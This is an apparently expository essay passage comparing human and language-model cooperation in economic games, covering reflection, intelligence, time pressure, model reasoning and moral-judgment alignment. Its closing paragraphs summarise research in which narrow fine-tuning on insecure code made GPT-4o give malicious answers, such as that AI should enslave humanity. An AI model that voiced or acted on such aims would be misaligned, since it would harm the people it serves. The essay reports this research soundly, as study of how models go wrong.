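| You defect | 50 for you, 12 for him | 25 each |

If the two play only once, a selfish player defects, because defecting earns 50 rather than 48 if the partner cooperates and 25 rather than 12 if he defects. A player who cares about the partner may cooperate, depending on what she expects him to do. By the formula from the worked example, if she is sure he will cooperate, cooperating is better for her when 48 + 48*w* is more than 50 + 12*w*, which requires a *w* above about 0.06. If she is sure he will defect, she needs a *w* above 0.52. The mostly selfish agent, with a *w* of 0.2, would cooperate only if it thought its partner was more than about 61% likely to cooperate. A single defection may therefore reflect an expectation that the partner will defect rather than indifference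 to him.

A purely selfish player may cooperate too if the game is likely to continue. Suppose that after each round there is a 75% chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Your partner cooperates until you defect, then defects for good. If you always cooperate, you can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points. If you defect at once, you can expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 points, because you gain 2 points in the first round but lose 23 in every later one.

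You may not know whether your partner cooperates until provoked or always defects. If you start by cooperating and then copy his last move, you earn 67 points more than a constant defector would against the first kind of partner, but 13 fewer against the second. So even if you care only about your own points, cooperation is worth trying if you think there is at least a 16% chance that he is the first kind. If the chance of another round is only 50%, you gain 21 points instead of 67, and he must be at least 38% likely to be the first kind.

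### Giving by reflective and impulsive people

Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), in *Social preferences and cognitive reflection*, compared dictators who differed on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose three questions each invite a wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Scores correlate with intelligence, though the test also measures whether people stop to check their first idea.

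Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara classed 40 of the 96 dictators with scores, all students in Rome, as reflective because they got at least two answers right, and 49 as impulsive because they gave at least two of the tempting wrong answers. Each dictator made 24 choices with a slider, and one choice, picked at random, determined what the pair received. In the standard version, giving more to the recipient left less for the dictator. The other versions changed whose money was at stake. The table shows how much people gave or kept as a percentage of the available range, where 0% is the least they could choose and 100% the most.

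| What the choice affected | Reflective | Impulsive |
|---|---|---|
| Both players, in opposite directions (standard) | Gave 8% | Gave 12% |
| Only the recipient | Gave 74% | Gave 64% |
| Both players, in the same direction | Gave 95% | Gave 95% |
| Only the dictator | Kept 99% | Kept 98% |

Reflective dictators gave less when giving cost them money (*p* = 0.036) and more when it was free (*p* = 0.039). The difference in what people kept when only their own money was at stake could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.095).

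The version in which giving was free best separates selfishness from hostility. Anyone with a slight concern for the recipient would give everything, and a selfish person would be indifferent. Someone who holds money back must be indifferent, careless, spiteful or unwilling to see the other player end up ahead. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara fitted a model that separates dislike of having less than others, which economists call envy, from dislike of having more, which they call guilt. The reflective dictators were somewhat more selfish, but in this version they were also somewhat less envious.

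*Deliberation favours social efficiency by making people disregard their relative shares* reports a similar pattern in the United States and India. Intuitive choices were more often egalitarian or spiteful, both of which depend on how one's own payoff compares with the other person's. Deliberative choices more often maximised the total payoff. The pattern appeared both when the researchers compared different people and when they changed how people decided. If the pattern holds generally, some hostile behaviour may depend on a quick comparison with others that people drop when they deliberate, and they would also lose some of their concern for equality.

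Carelessness could explain part of the Rome result. A selfish dictator who slightly misplaces the slider can only give too much, and one who means to give everything can only give too little. If impulsive people moved the slider less carefully, they would therefore seem more generous in the standard game and less generous when giving was free. But they should also have strayed from the best choice for both players when the two payoffs rose together, and in that version the groups barely differed.

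The gap in the standard game was less than four percentage points, and its direction varies between studies. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara cite work in which students with higher scores on a mathematics test gave more while those with higher university grades gave less, and another study in which school test scores made no difference. There is no consistent evidence that more able people are kinder or meaner when kindness costs money and nobody can return it.

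### Intelligence in repeated games

The results are much clearer when the same two people play repeatedly. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos recruited students from across the University of Warwick and gave them Raven's matrices, a test in which people pick the shape that completes a pattern. Two days later they put the higher and lower scorers in separate sessions without telling them why. Each student played the prisoner's dilemma with an anonymous partner, and after each round there was a 75% chance that the game would continue. When it ended, they started again with another partner. Play usually lasted 45 minutes in all.

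Both groups cooperated about equally often in the first five games. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% among the high scorers and stayed at about 40% among the low scorers. In *Why societies cooperate*, a summary for general readers, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018) describe this as almost full cooperation among the high scorers and a decline from the initial level among the low scorers.

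Much of the gap arose because low scorers more often defected immediately after a round in which both players had cooperated. This gained them 2 extra points, but their partners usually defected in response. Proto and colleagues count such defections as errors because they were not the best move under any of the strategies the researchers identified. They compare them to goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule but fails to apply it. In an experiment by Duncan and colleagues, people had to read out letters from one side of a display and switch sides when they saw a minus sign. Those with lower intelligence scores more often failed to switch.

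Small differences in how often players lapsed in this way grew into large differences in cooperation, because each lapse gave a partner reason to defect. High scorers were no more forgiving than low scorers and, if anything, punished defection slightly more often, which taught their partners not to defect.

Proto and colleagues checked this explanation with games that offer no quick gain from breaking an agreement. In a stag hunt, two players get 48 points each if both hunt a stag. A player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing, so once both are hunting stags, neither gains by switching, even for one round. High and low scorers reached this arrangement equally well and kept to it. Higher scorers did better only where keeping an agreement meant passing up an immediate profit.

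Lapses explain only part of the gap, because many low scorers seem to have settled on always defecting. Proto and colleagues estimated that 44% of low scorers did so in their last five games, compared with under 5% of high scorers. A low scorer who cooperated until their partner defected would have earned 28% more than a constant defector in the same sessions. But the incentive to cooperate was weaker than among high scorers, since a player surrounded by defectors has less to gain by cooperating.

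This is a laboratory version of Build from the worked example. Cooperation was the most profitable policy, and the people who were better at understanding and following it cooperated more. A purely selfish person would do the same. When Proto and colleagues reduced the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one session of high scorers. Someone who cooperated out of general kindness would have had the same reason to cooperate in the shorter games.

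The students' own explanations also give no sign that the high scorers were kinder. Afterwards Proto and colleagues asked whether they had cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice, and the two groups gave similar answers. The researchers also ran separate sessions for people who scored high or low on agreeableness, a trait that includes altruism and trust. The agreeable students cooperated about ten percentage points more in the first round, but the difference became small as everyone gained experience. Intelligence instead affected what students learned to do as they played, so the gap between the intelligence groups grew with experience.

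The payoffs gave selfish and caring players the same reason to cooperate, so the game couldn't show whether the high scorers cared only about money. An earlier experiment that Proto and colleagues discuss suggests a motive beyond self-interest. Burks and colleagues had people play a single round of a trust game, in which one player can send money to another, who may then return some. More intelligent people sent more. As receivers, they also returned more than others did to generous senders and less to stingy ones. A selfish receiver would have returned nothing in either case. The more intelligent players seem to have had some taste for reciprocity, which is narrower than benevolence and also made them harsher towards stingy senders.

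Sessions that mixed high and low scorers provide a small test of whether clever people exploit others. Cooperation rose over time among both high and low scorers, and their payoffs grew closer, which Proto and colleagues take as evidence against exploitation. Low scorers also did better in these sessions than among themselves. Even a selfish player, if able, has good reason to teach a less able one to cooperate when the two will keep meeting.

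Similar differences appear between universities. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, cite an analysis of repeated prisoner's dilemmas at many American colleges. Cooperation was 5% to 8% higher for every additional 100 points in a college's average score on the SAT, a common entrance test. In their own survey of 759 Chinese students, scores on Raven's matrices correlated about equally with students' ratings of their own helpfulness (0.29), empathy (0.30) and mindfulness (0.28). One possible reason for the similar correlations is that students who rushed through the session for course credit did badly on the puzzles and gave lukewarm answers to everything else.

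### When players know each other's scores

The Warwick students didn't know how intelligent their partners were. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when players knew their partners' intelligence scores. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when those partners scored lower.

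This distrust fits the calculation above, since someone who expects her partner to lapse has less to gain from cooperating, even if she has nothing against him. The low scorers at Warwick did lapse more often, so the suspicion had some basis, but acting on it would have lost the gains that mixed pairs made when nobody knew the scores. In two early sessions, Proto and colleagues had told students their own scores and the session average, and this made no apparent difference. The harm seems to come from knowing how a particular partner compares with oneself.

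Lambrecht and colleagues also used the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players earn something only if they coordinate, but each prefers a different way of doing so. They can share the benefits by taking turns. When the preferred outcome paid only slightly more, the more intelligent players who knew the scores tried to force it on their partners, and coordination broke down. When it paid much more, they gave way. If they had only wanted to exploit weaker players, they would have done the reverse, since they had more to gain by insisting when the payoffs were more unequal. They may have given way because they expected their partners to resist harder. How they used their advantage depended heavily on the payoffs, so neither result is good evidence of a fixed motive.

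### Time pressure and cooperation

More and less intelligent people also differ in other ways, such as schooling and income, so differences in how they play may not be due to intelligence. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to decide quickly or slowly, though this changes how much they deliberate, not how intelligent they are.

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more to a public good when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait. They proposed that people learn in daily life that cooperation usually benefits them, because they meet the same people again. On their account, people bring this habit to an anonymous, one-off game unless they stop to think and notice that cooperating doesn't benefit them there. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues contrast this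 with Don Moore and George Loewenstein's view that self-interest comes quickly and that people need time to recognise what they owe to others.

The two views also disagree about what people want. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* describes Rand's hypothesis as one in which people have cooperative intuitions but selfish preferences, and a rival account based on self-control as one in which they have selfish intuitions but cooperative preferences. If Rand is right, deliberation reveals selfish preferences that intuitive cooperation had hidden, whereas if the rival account is right, it lets people override selfish impulses and cooperate as they prefer.

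The best evidence suggests that time pressure has little or no effect, and if it has none, neither explanation is needed. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined 21 new attempts to reproduce one of the 2012 experiments, all with an analysis plan fixed in advance. People under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait. In the original data, they contributed 8.6 points more.

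The original analysis excluded everyone who missed the time limit. This matters because 66% of the people under time pressure in the replications missed it. When Bouwmeester and colleagues excluded them too, the hurried group seemed to contribute 10 points more. They concluded that this difference probably came from which people were left in the analysis, not from hurry.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a third of people are quick deciders who contribute 65% of their money however long they have, and the other two thirds are slow deciders who contribute 50%. Only the quick deciders meet the deadline, so the hurried group seems to contribute 65%. Nearly everyone manages to wait, so the delayed group includes both kinds and contributes 55%. Time pressure therefore appears to raise contributions by ten percentage points, although it changed nobody's choice.

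People who decide quickly may well differ from those who decide slowly. Tinghög and colleagues cite evidence that people often answer fast because they have a strong preference, not because they are relying on intuition. A very generous person and a very selfish one may both decide quickly, while someone torn between generosity and selfishness takes longer.

Later meta-analyses have mostly supported the sceptics. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments on cooperation that used time pressure, distraction and other methods to make people rely on intuition. They found a small average increase in cooperation, but it depended entirely on six experiments in which the instructions encouraged people to follow their emotions. Players may simply have taken such instructions as a sign that the experimenter wanted them to be generous.

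Dictator games have had similar results. Tinghög and colleagues had more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States choose between keeping money and giving it to charity. Neither time pressure nor cognitive load (keeping the mind busy with another task) affected how much they gave. Rand and colleagues had earlier pooled 22 studies and found that intuition made women more generous and, less certainly, made men more selfish. But 13 of those studies were unpublished work from their own laboratory, and Tinghög and colleagues found no such difference between the sexes.

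An average effect of zero could still result from opposite effects in different people. Nava and colleagues tested 382 people aged 12 to 79 and found that hurry was associated with more cooperation among people in their twenties and those over 60, but less among teenagers. It made no difference among people aged 31 to 60, who contributed the most. The evidence is fragile because many of the estimates were significant in only one version of the analysis, and dividing people into four age groups makes a chance pattern more likely.

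Their most robust finding was that people's contributions closely matched what they expected others to contribute. Players gave only 61% of what they had given before when they learned that their partners tended to contribute little, and about as much as before when they learned that their partners tended to be generous. The game was played only once, so a selfish player had no reason to give anything in either case.

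### First choices and considered choices

Time-pressure experiments compare the average choices of two groups, so they can't show whether a particular person changed her mind. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021), in *Intuition rather than deliberation determines selfish and prosocial choices*, instead asked each person to choose twice. Players first answered under time pressure while holding something else in memory, which left them little chance to deliberate. They then saw the same problem again and could think for as long as they liked before giving a final answer.

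Across seven studies and several games, Bago and colleagues found that most people who made a selfish final choice had made it from the start, and so had most people who made a generous one. If people were selfish by instinct and generous only on reflection, most of those who ended up generous should have begun by choosing selfishly, and if people were generous by instinct, most of those who ended up selfish should have begun by choosing generously. The researchers concluded that people differ mainly in their intuitions, and that deliberation usually doesn't change these.

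This suggests that a moment's thought neither makes selfish people kinder nor exposes kind people as selfish. It also explains why the average effect of time pressure should be close to zero. But some people may have repeated their first answer to appear consistent, or because they saw no reason to reconsider a decision about a small sum. The choices were also simple, and someone dividing money with a stranger has little to discover by thinking longer. A person deciding whether to report a colleague's fraud, however, might realise after an hour that other people would lose their pensions.

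### Cognitive control in honest people and cheats

Deliberation could still matter when people depart from their usual conduct. In *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters but cheating in those who are honest*, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020) scanned people's brains during a task in which they could cheat for money. Participants looked for three differences between two pictures and earned a reward by saying they had found all three, although some pairs had fewer. The researchers could therefore tell which individual answers were false, which is not possible when people report a private die roll.

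The researchers studied cognitive control, the ability to hold back a habitual response in favour of another. *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, a commentary on the study, gives the main result: people who cheated often were less likely to cheat when their inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in holding back responses, was more active, while people who were usually honest were more likely to.

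Speer and colleagues explain this with the idea of a moral default, which is what a person does without special effort. A habitual cheat who wants to think of himself as decent has to restrain himself to be honest now and then, and an honest person who would like the money has to overcome her reluctance to lie. Both have at least two motives, and control helps them act on the one they usually don't follow.

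Most brain regions do more than one job, so activity in one doesn't prove that a person is exercising control. To address this, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021), in *Cognitive control promotes either honesty or dishonesty, depending on one's moral default*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people did a Stroop task, which requires control. Typically, someone sees the word "red" in blue letters and has to name the colour of the letters. They used the pattern of activity from this task to estimate when the same people would cheat in another task, and again found opposite relationships in honest people and cheats. This makes the interpretation more plausible, but both studies are correlational, so an honest person may cheat because she exercises control, or the activity may reflect the discomfort of doing something unusual.

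Experiments that interfere with mental control can help to decide whether it reveals or removes selfish motives. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (Reis, Pfister and Foerster, 2022), people reported private die rolls for money while remembering strings of letters. In two of three experiments, they lied less when the strings were longer. The moral default theory holds that distracted people fall back on what they usually do, so it can explain this result if most participants were honest by default. It also predicts that distraction would make habitual cheats lie more, which an average over all participants can't show.

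*The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences in moral default* describes a better test, because the researchers measured how often each person cheated before putting some of them under stress. Stress considerably increased cheating among people who already cheated. It slightly reduced cheating among honest people when the researchers excluded the most extreme tenth of participants, but with everyone included, stress mainly affected the cheats. If stress weakens control, this supports the idea that cheats need control to be honest. The evidence that honest people need control to cheat is weaker, partly because someone who almost never cheats can hardly become more honest.

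These results make it hard to say that deliberation reveals a person's true motive. When a usually honest woman occasionally talks herself into cheating, her desire for the money and her dislike of lying are both real, but the dislike is usually stronger. A habitual cheat's occasional honesty also reflects a real motive. Nor does deliberation specifically override selfishness, since it can override honesty just as well. A person's choices over many occasions are better evidence of the balance between her motives than a single choice made after thinking hard.

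Some evidence suggests that people have such a balance and don't merely react to each game separately. *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood* reports that children who cooperated in a public goods game also tended to share in a dictator game and to avoid lying, but weren't especially inclined to punish people who broke the rules.

None of these studies shows where a moral default comes from, and earlier thinking may have helped to form it. A taxi driver who once worked out that tourists don't know the way may now take the long route without thinking. In an experiment that made him decide quickly, his dishonesty would look intuitive, although it began with reasoning.

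## Experiments on language models of different ability

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of human writing to predict text. Its developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Nobody knows whether such a program feels anything, but it can have a motive in a limited sense if its choices follow a stable pattern. In a game where it can keep money or give it to a partner, a model is selfish in this sense if it keeps the money whoever the partner is and however the experimenter words the question. If it keeps the money in one game but gives it away in a similar one, it has at most a separate habit for each game.

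Experimenters can make comparisons with language models that they can't make with people. They can ask a model the same question a hundred times without its earlier answers affecting later ones. They can also make it answer immediately or write out its reasoning first, without losing participants who miss a deadline. Developers release models in several sizes with roughly the same training, so experimenters can compare models that differ mainly in size. Size is measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and larger models are usually more capable. In this section, ability means size, reasoning before answering or general capability, depending on the experiment.

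The drawback is that models are trained on text about these experiments, and the points have no value to them. A model may keep its points because it learned that this is the textbook answer.

### Reasoning and giving

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether thinking makes language models less generous, as Rand, Greene and Nowak had proposed it does for people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally answers without reasoning first, played a public goods game with three other players. Each had 100 points to keep or contribute, and the experimenters doubled the contributions and split them equally among the four. A player who contributed therefore lost 50 points, while the other three gained 150 between them. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33% of trials,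 and most of the drop appeared by five or six steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced contributions by 58%.

The model was the same throughout, so differences in training can't explain the drop, but the instructions might. In one trial, the steps GPT-4o wrote included ensuring self-interest, though the rules included no instruction to look after itself. A request to reconsider may also imply that the first answer was wrong. GPT-4o nearly always began by contributing, so if it changed its answer, it could only become less generous. A model that began by keeping its points would have been a useful control.

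Li and Shirado then compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, in 100 trials of each game. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who received double.

| Model | Share given in dictator game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
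| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version was less generous in all twelve comparisons. But only the Claude pair is a single model with reasoning switched on and off, and it cooperated only slightly less with reasoning on. The other pairs also differ in training, which could explain some of the gap. DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning.

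These results don't fit a simple selfish motive either. By the formula from the worked example, an agent gives in a dictator game only if its *w* is at least 1. It cooperates in this prisoner's dilemma if its *w* is above 0.5, because the partner gains twice what the agent loses. An agent that gives in the dictator game should therefore cooperate in the dilemma. But DeepSeek-V3 gave away half its points in the dictator game and cooperated in only 3% of dilemmas. It might dislike unequal outcomes and expect its partner to defect. Or it might have given the usual answers from its training text, that an equal split is fair and that defection is the rational move in a prisoner's dilemma.

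The models showed little sign of hostility. In another game, they learned that a partner had failed to share with them, and could give up 6 points to take 30 away from him. By the formula, any agent with a *w* below −0.2 would do this. GPT-4o did so in 13 of 100 trials and o1 in 4. When one player took points from another and the model could punish the taker on the same terms, GPT-4o did so in 98 trials and o1 in 59. So o1 was less willing than GPT-4o to give up points to help or hurt people. In the DeepSeek and Claude pairs, reasoning increased some kinds of punishment and reduced others.

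Groups of four also played the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of only o1 contributed about 20% of the time and earned less than a fifth as much as groups of only GPT-4o. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. The more able students at Warwick had learned to cooperate when they played repeatedly with the same partner, but o1 did not, even though its groups earned much less as a result. Its task was harder in one respect, because a player in a group of four can't punish one free-rider by withholding contributions without also hurting the other two.

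### Public goods with rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models punish free-riders. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6. Before contributing, players chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another and a group without this option.

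The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. People in the experiment that inspired the game contributed 18.3. OpenAI's o1-mini free-rode the most, giving five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions.

All of the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and none had a version with the reasoning switched off. The best comparison within one model comes from o3-mini, which users can set to low, medium or high reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, which is the opposite of what the study's title suggests. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at high effort, and in that run the players were sharply divided, with 66% of contributions at 15 tokens or more and 30% at five or fewer. They also punished one another so much that they earned about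 37 tokens each per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

The models had to explain their choices. Llama 3.3 70B, the most generous, wrote in one round that contributing everything would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. This is a mistake, because in a group of seven a player gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes. Llama also gave the possibility that others would reward it as a reason, which was a better one. In another game, o1-mini wrote that it could maximise its own payoff by contributing nothing.

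If both explanations are accurate, the two models had much the same goal and o1-mini was better at arithmetic. The difference between them would then resemble the change in the three-year-olds who stopped telling the truth about the hidden sweets once they understood that they could mislead someone. But a model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice. The cooperative models also gave the good of the group as a reason for some of their choices, so a misunderstanding can't explain all of their generosity.

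### Twenty-five models in 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven companies in 38 games. The models played against each other or against fixed strategies, such as copying the partner's last move. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, and the instructions stated how many rounds there would be. Ten of the games were about cooperation, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time in these ten games, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 71.5% of the time. The models differed much less in games that reward coordination or competitive skill.

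In three pairs of models, reasoning did not consistently increase or decrease cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without reasoning and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cooperated 36.6% of the time, compared with 31.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning improved play in all three pairs in games that require thinking several steps ahead.

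These results contradict the general claim that reasoning makes models selfish. Each version of Claude Haiku played about 500 games, so the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly five percentage points, far too small to hide a drop as large as the one between GPT-4o and o1. Reasoning might still reduce cooperation in games played only once. In a ten-round game, a player who thinks ahead finds reasons both to cooperate and to defect, and these may cancel out. But even in one-off games the effect depends on the model, since reasoning barely changed how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated.

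Affonso's list of non-thinking models also complicates the comparison, because it includes GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, which OpenAI built to reason before they answer, though users don't see the full reasoning. They cooperated 6.3% and 1.5% of the time. Their predecessors, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano, do not reason first, and they cooperated 38.5% and 15.1% of the time. Li and Shirado's results would predict this drop, although much else changed between the two generations.

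Affonso also concludes that one can't infer how cooperative a model is from capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. The study doesn't report a correlation between cooperation and any benchmark, so this is a claim rather than a finding, but the cooperation rates give it some support. Under the same conditions, cooperation rose from 23% with GPT-5.3 to 48% with GPT-5.4, but fell from 56% with Gemini 3 Pro to 36% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each new version was more capable than the last, greater capability went with more cooperation in OpenAI's models and less in Google's.

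Within a generation, larger models tended to cooperate more. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated more than the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano, and GPT-5 Mini more than GPT-5 Nano. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 32 percentage points more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the largest gap, though part of it may come from the opponents they faced. Opus played only against fixed strategies, while Haiku also played against other models, some of which defected constantly. As a result, Opus was responding to a cooperative move in 72% of its turns, and Haiku in only 50%.

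One can roughly correct for this, because Affonso reports how each model responded to its partner's last move. Opus cooperated 93% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, while Haiku cooperated 69% and 5% of the time. If each had faced equal numbers of cooperative and uncooperative moves, Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku about 37%, which shrinks the gap from 32 points to 12. The larger model still seems more cooperative, but much of the original difference came from how often its partners cooperated.

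According to Affonso, the company that made a model predicts its cooperation better than anything else. One can calculate from the 25 published rates that the developer accounts for about 40% of the variation, but sorting the same models at random into seven groups of the same sizes as the developers' groups would account for 25% on average. Anthropic's models stand out, but there is only weak evidence that the other companies give their models a characteristic level of cooperation.

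### Cooperation in the last round

A model's choice in the last round of a game is more revealing than its average across rounds, because its partner can no longer retaliate. The last round is therefore a small test of whether the model cooperates only when it benefits from it.

| Model | Cooperated in round 9 | Cooperated in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 32% |
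| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 behaved like a selfish player who understands the game. A partner who knew only their averages over all ten rounds, 56% and 54%, would not have expected this. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but grants that the model may not have applied the logic of the last round to its choice. The samples are also small, with only 72 games for Opus.

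Even if Opus does value cooperation for its own sake, its conduct looks more like reciprocity than concern for its partner's welfare. In the standard version of the dilemma, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In the last round, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate will cooperate too only if *w*, the weight it gives its partner's points relative to its own, is above 0.67. If it expects its partner to defect, *w* need only be above 0.25, because cooperating then helps the partner more. An agent with a fixed concern for its partner would therefore be readier to help a likely defector. Over the whole game, Opus almost never cooperated after its partner defected. Before the last round, however, it could have been defecting to get its partner to cooperate later, so this doesn't rule out concern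 for the partner.

### The same models in different games

Several models appeared in more than one of the three studies. If models had stable motives, a model that was generous in one study should have been fairly generous in the others.

| Model | One-off games: prisoner's dilemma, public good | Share contributed with rewards and punishments | Cooperation across ten games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96%, 100% | not tested | 8% |
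| DeepSeek-V3 | 3%, 23% | 72% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0%, 0% | not tested | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 94% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | not tested | 74% | 50% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash almost always cooperated in Li and Shirado's study and almost never did in Affonso's. Its partners can't have provoked the low rate in Affonso's study, because it cooperated only 13% of the time in the first round, before it had seen them act. The wording may matter more. Li and Shirado offered the option to "give" points to a partner, which sounds kind, while Affonso offered a choice between two letters with payoffs attached. Llama 3.3 70B contributed more than people did in one study, and in another it cooperated slightly more often with partners who had just defected than with those who had just cooperated.

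People also change their behaviour when the options or norms change, as List's dictators did, but few would go from 96% to 8%. It is therefore safer to describe how most of these models play a particular game than how selfish they are. Reasoning models may also be no less generous than a typical person. Affonso puts the typical human gift in a dictator game at 20% to 30%, and three of the four reasoning models in Li and Shirado's experiment gave between 28% and 32%.

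### Agreement with human moral judgments

In a different kind of experiment, more capable models do seem to have better morals. The Moral Machine is an online survey that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about a driverless car that can't avoid a fatal accident. Respondents decide, for example, whether the car should swerve to spare a child and kill an old man. The survey measures how much each of nine features, such as age, sex, social status and the number of people at risk, changes the chance that respondents will spare someone.

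Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put such dilemmas to 52 models and calculated how far each model's nine preferences lay from the human ones. Among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the work to 75 versions of models, ranging from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, and found a stronger correlation of −0.73. The relationship was roughly

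distance ∝ size^−0.10

so a model ten times larger is about 21% closer to human preferences, and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance on this scale.

Reasoning also brought models' judgments closer to people's, mostly in small models. According to Takemoto's fitted equation, it brought a model with a billion parameters about 30% closer and one with 100 billion about 9% closer, and it made no difference at around 550 billion. In Li and Shirado's games, by contrast, reasoning usually made models less generous. The two results are compatible because a model gives up nothing of its own when it says whom a car should spare. The Moral Machine tests something close to moral competence, and a selfish model that understood people well could score very highly.

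A model that agrees with people is not necessarily better than one that doesn't. Respondents to the survey tended to spare fit people over overweight people and high-status people over low-status people. Ahmad and Takemoto found that Claude 3 Opus had the opposite preferences, and this accounts for much of its distance from humans. Many people would not consider the model worse for this difference. The GPT-4 models lost marks because they shared people's preferences but applied them too strongly, almost always sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

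Newer versions did not reliably match people better. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's distance from people rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1, and GPT-4o was further from people than GPT-4. Two models of the same size can therefore differ more than models of very different sizes, which suggests that training matters a great deal.

### Safety training as an explanation

Myers and Everett argue that more capable models agree with people mainly because their developers work hard to make them do so. Developers have people rate a model's answers, train it to produce more answers like those rated highly, and test it for harmful behaviour before release. They say a capable model without this training would not show the same agreement. Myers and Everett offer no measurements to support this, but it is plausible, since the companies that can afford the largest models can also afford the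 most safety training.

Takemoto preferred models trained to follow instructions, because others often fail to give a usable answer, so his data can't settle the matter. Larger models did tend to be closer to people within each of the main model families, where the training is presumably similar. This suggests that size has some effect, though larger models may learn more from the same safety training. After he allowed for size, a model's release date did not help predict how close it was to people, which counts slightly against the idea that better training methods explain the trend. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little time for methods to improve.

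Further training can also make a model's moral judgments less human. Affonso cites an experiment by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues on the preference for harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. The bias was about 5 percentage points in people and 45 in models, and training on human ratings had amplified it. The best test would compare the judgments of models of several sizes before and after safety training. If the larger models were closer to people even before safety training, that training could not fully explain the similarity.

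Myers and Everett also claim that a capable model can lose its good behaviour without losing its ability. Jan Betley and colleagues found evidence for this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and receives code with security flaws, without any warning. When they then asked it a selected set of questions on other subjects, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humanity, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

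Betley and colleagues also trained a copy on examples in which the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class, and that copy did not become malicious. The implied intention to harm the user, rather than the bad code, apparently caused the malice. Other researchers later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters, so it doesn't require great ability. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse the effect.

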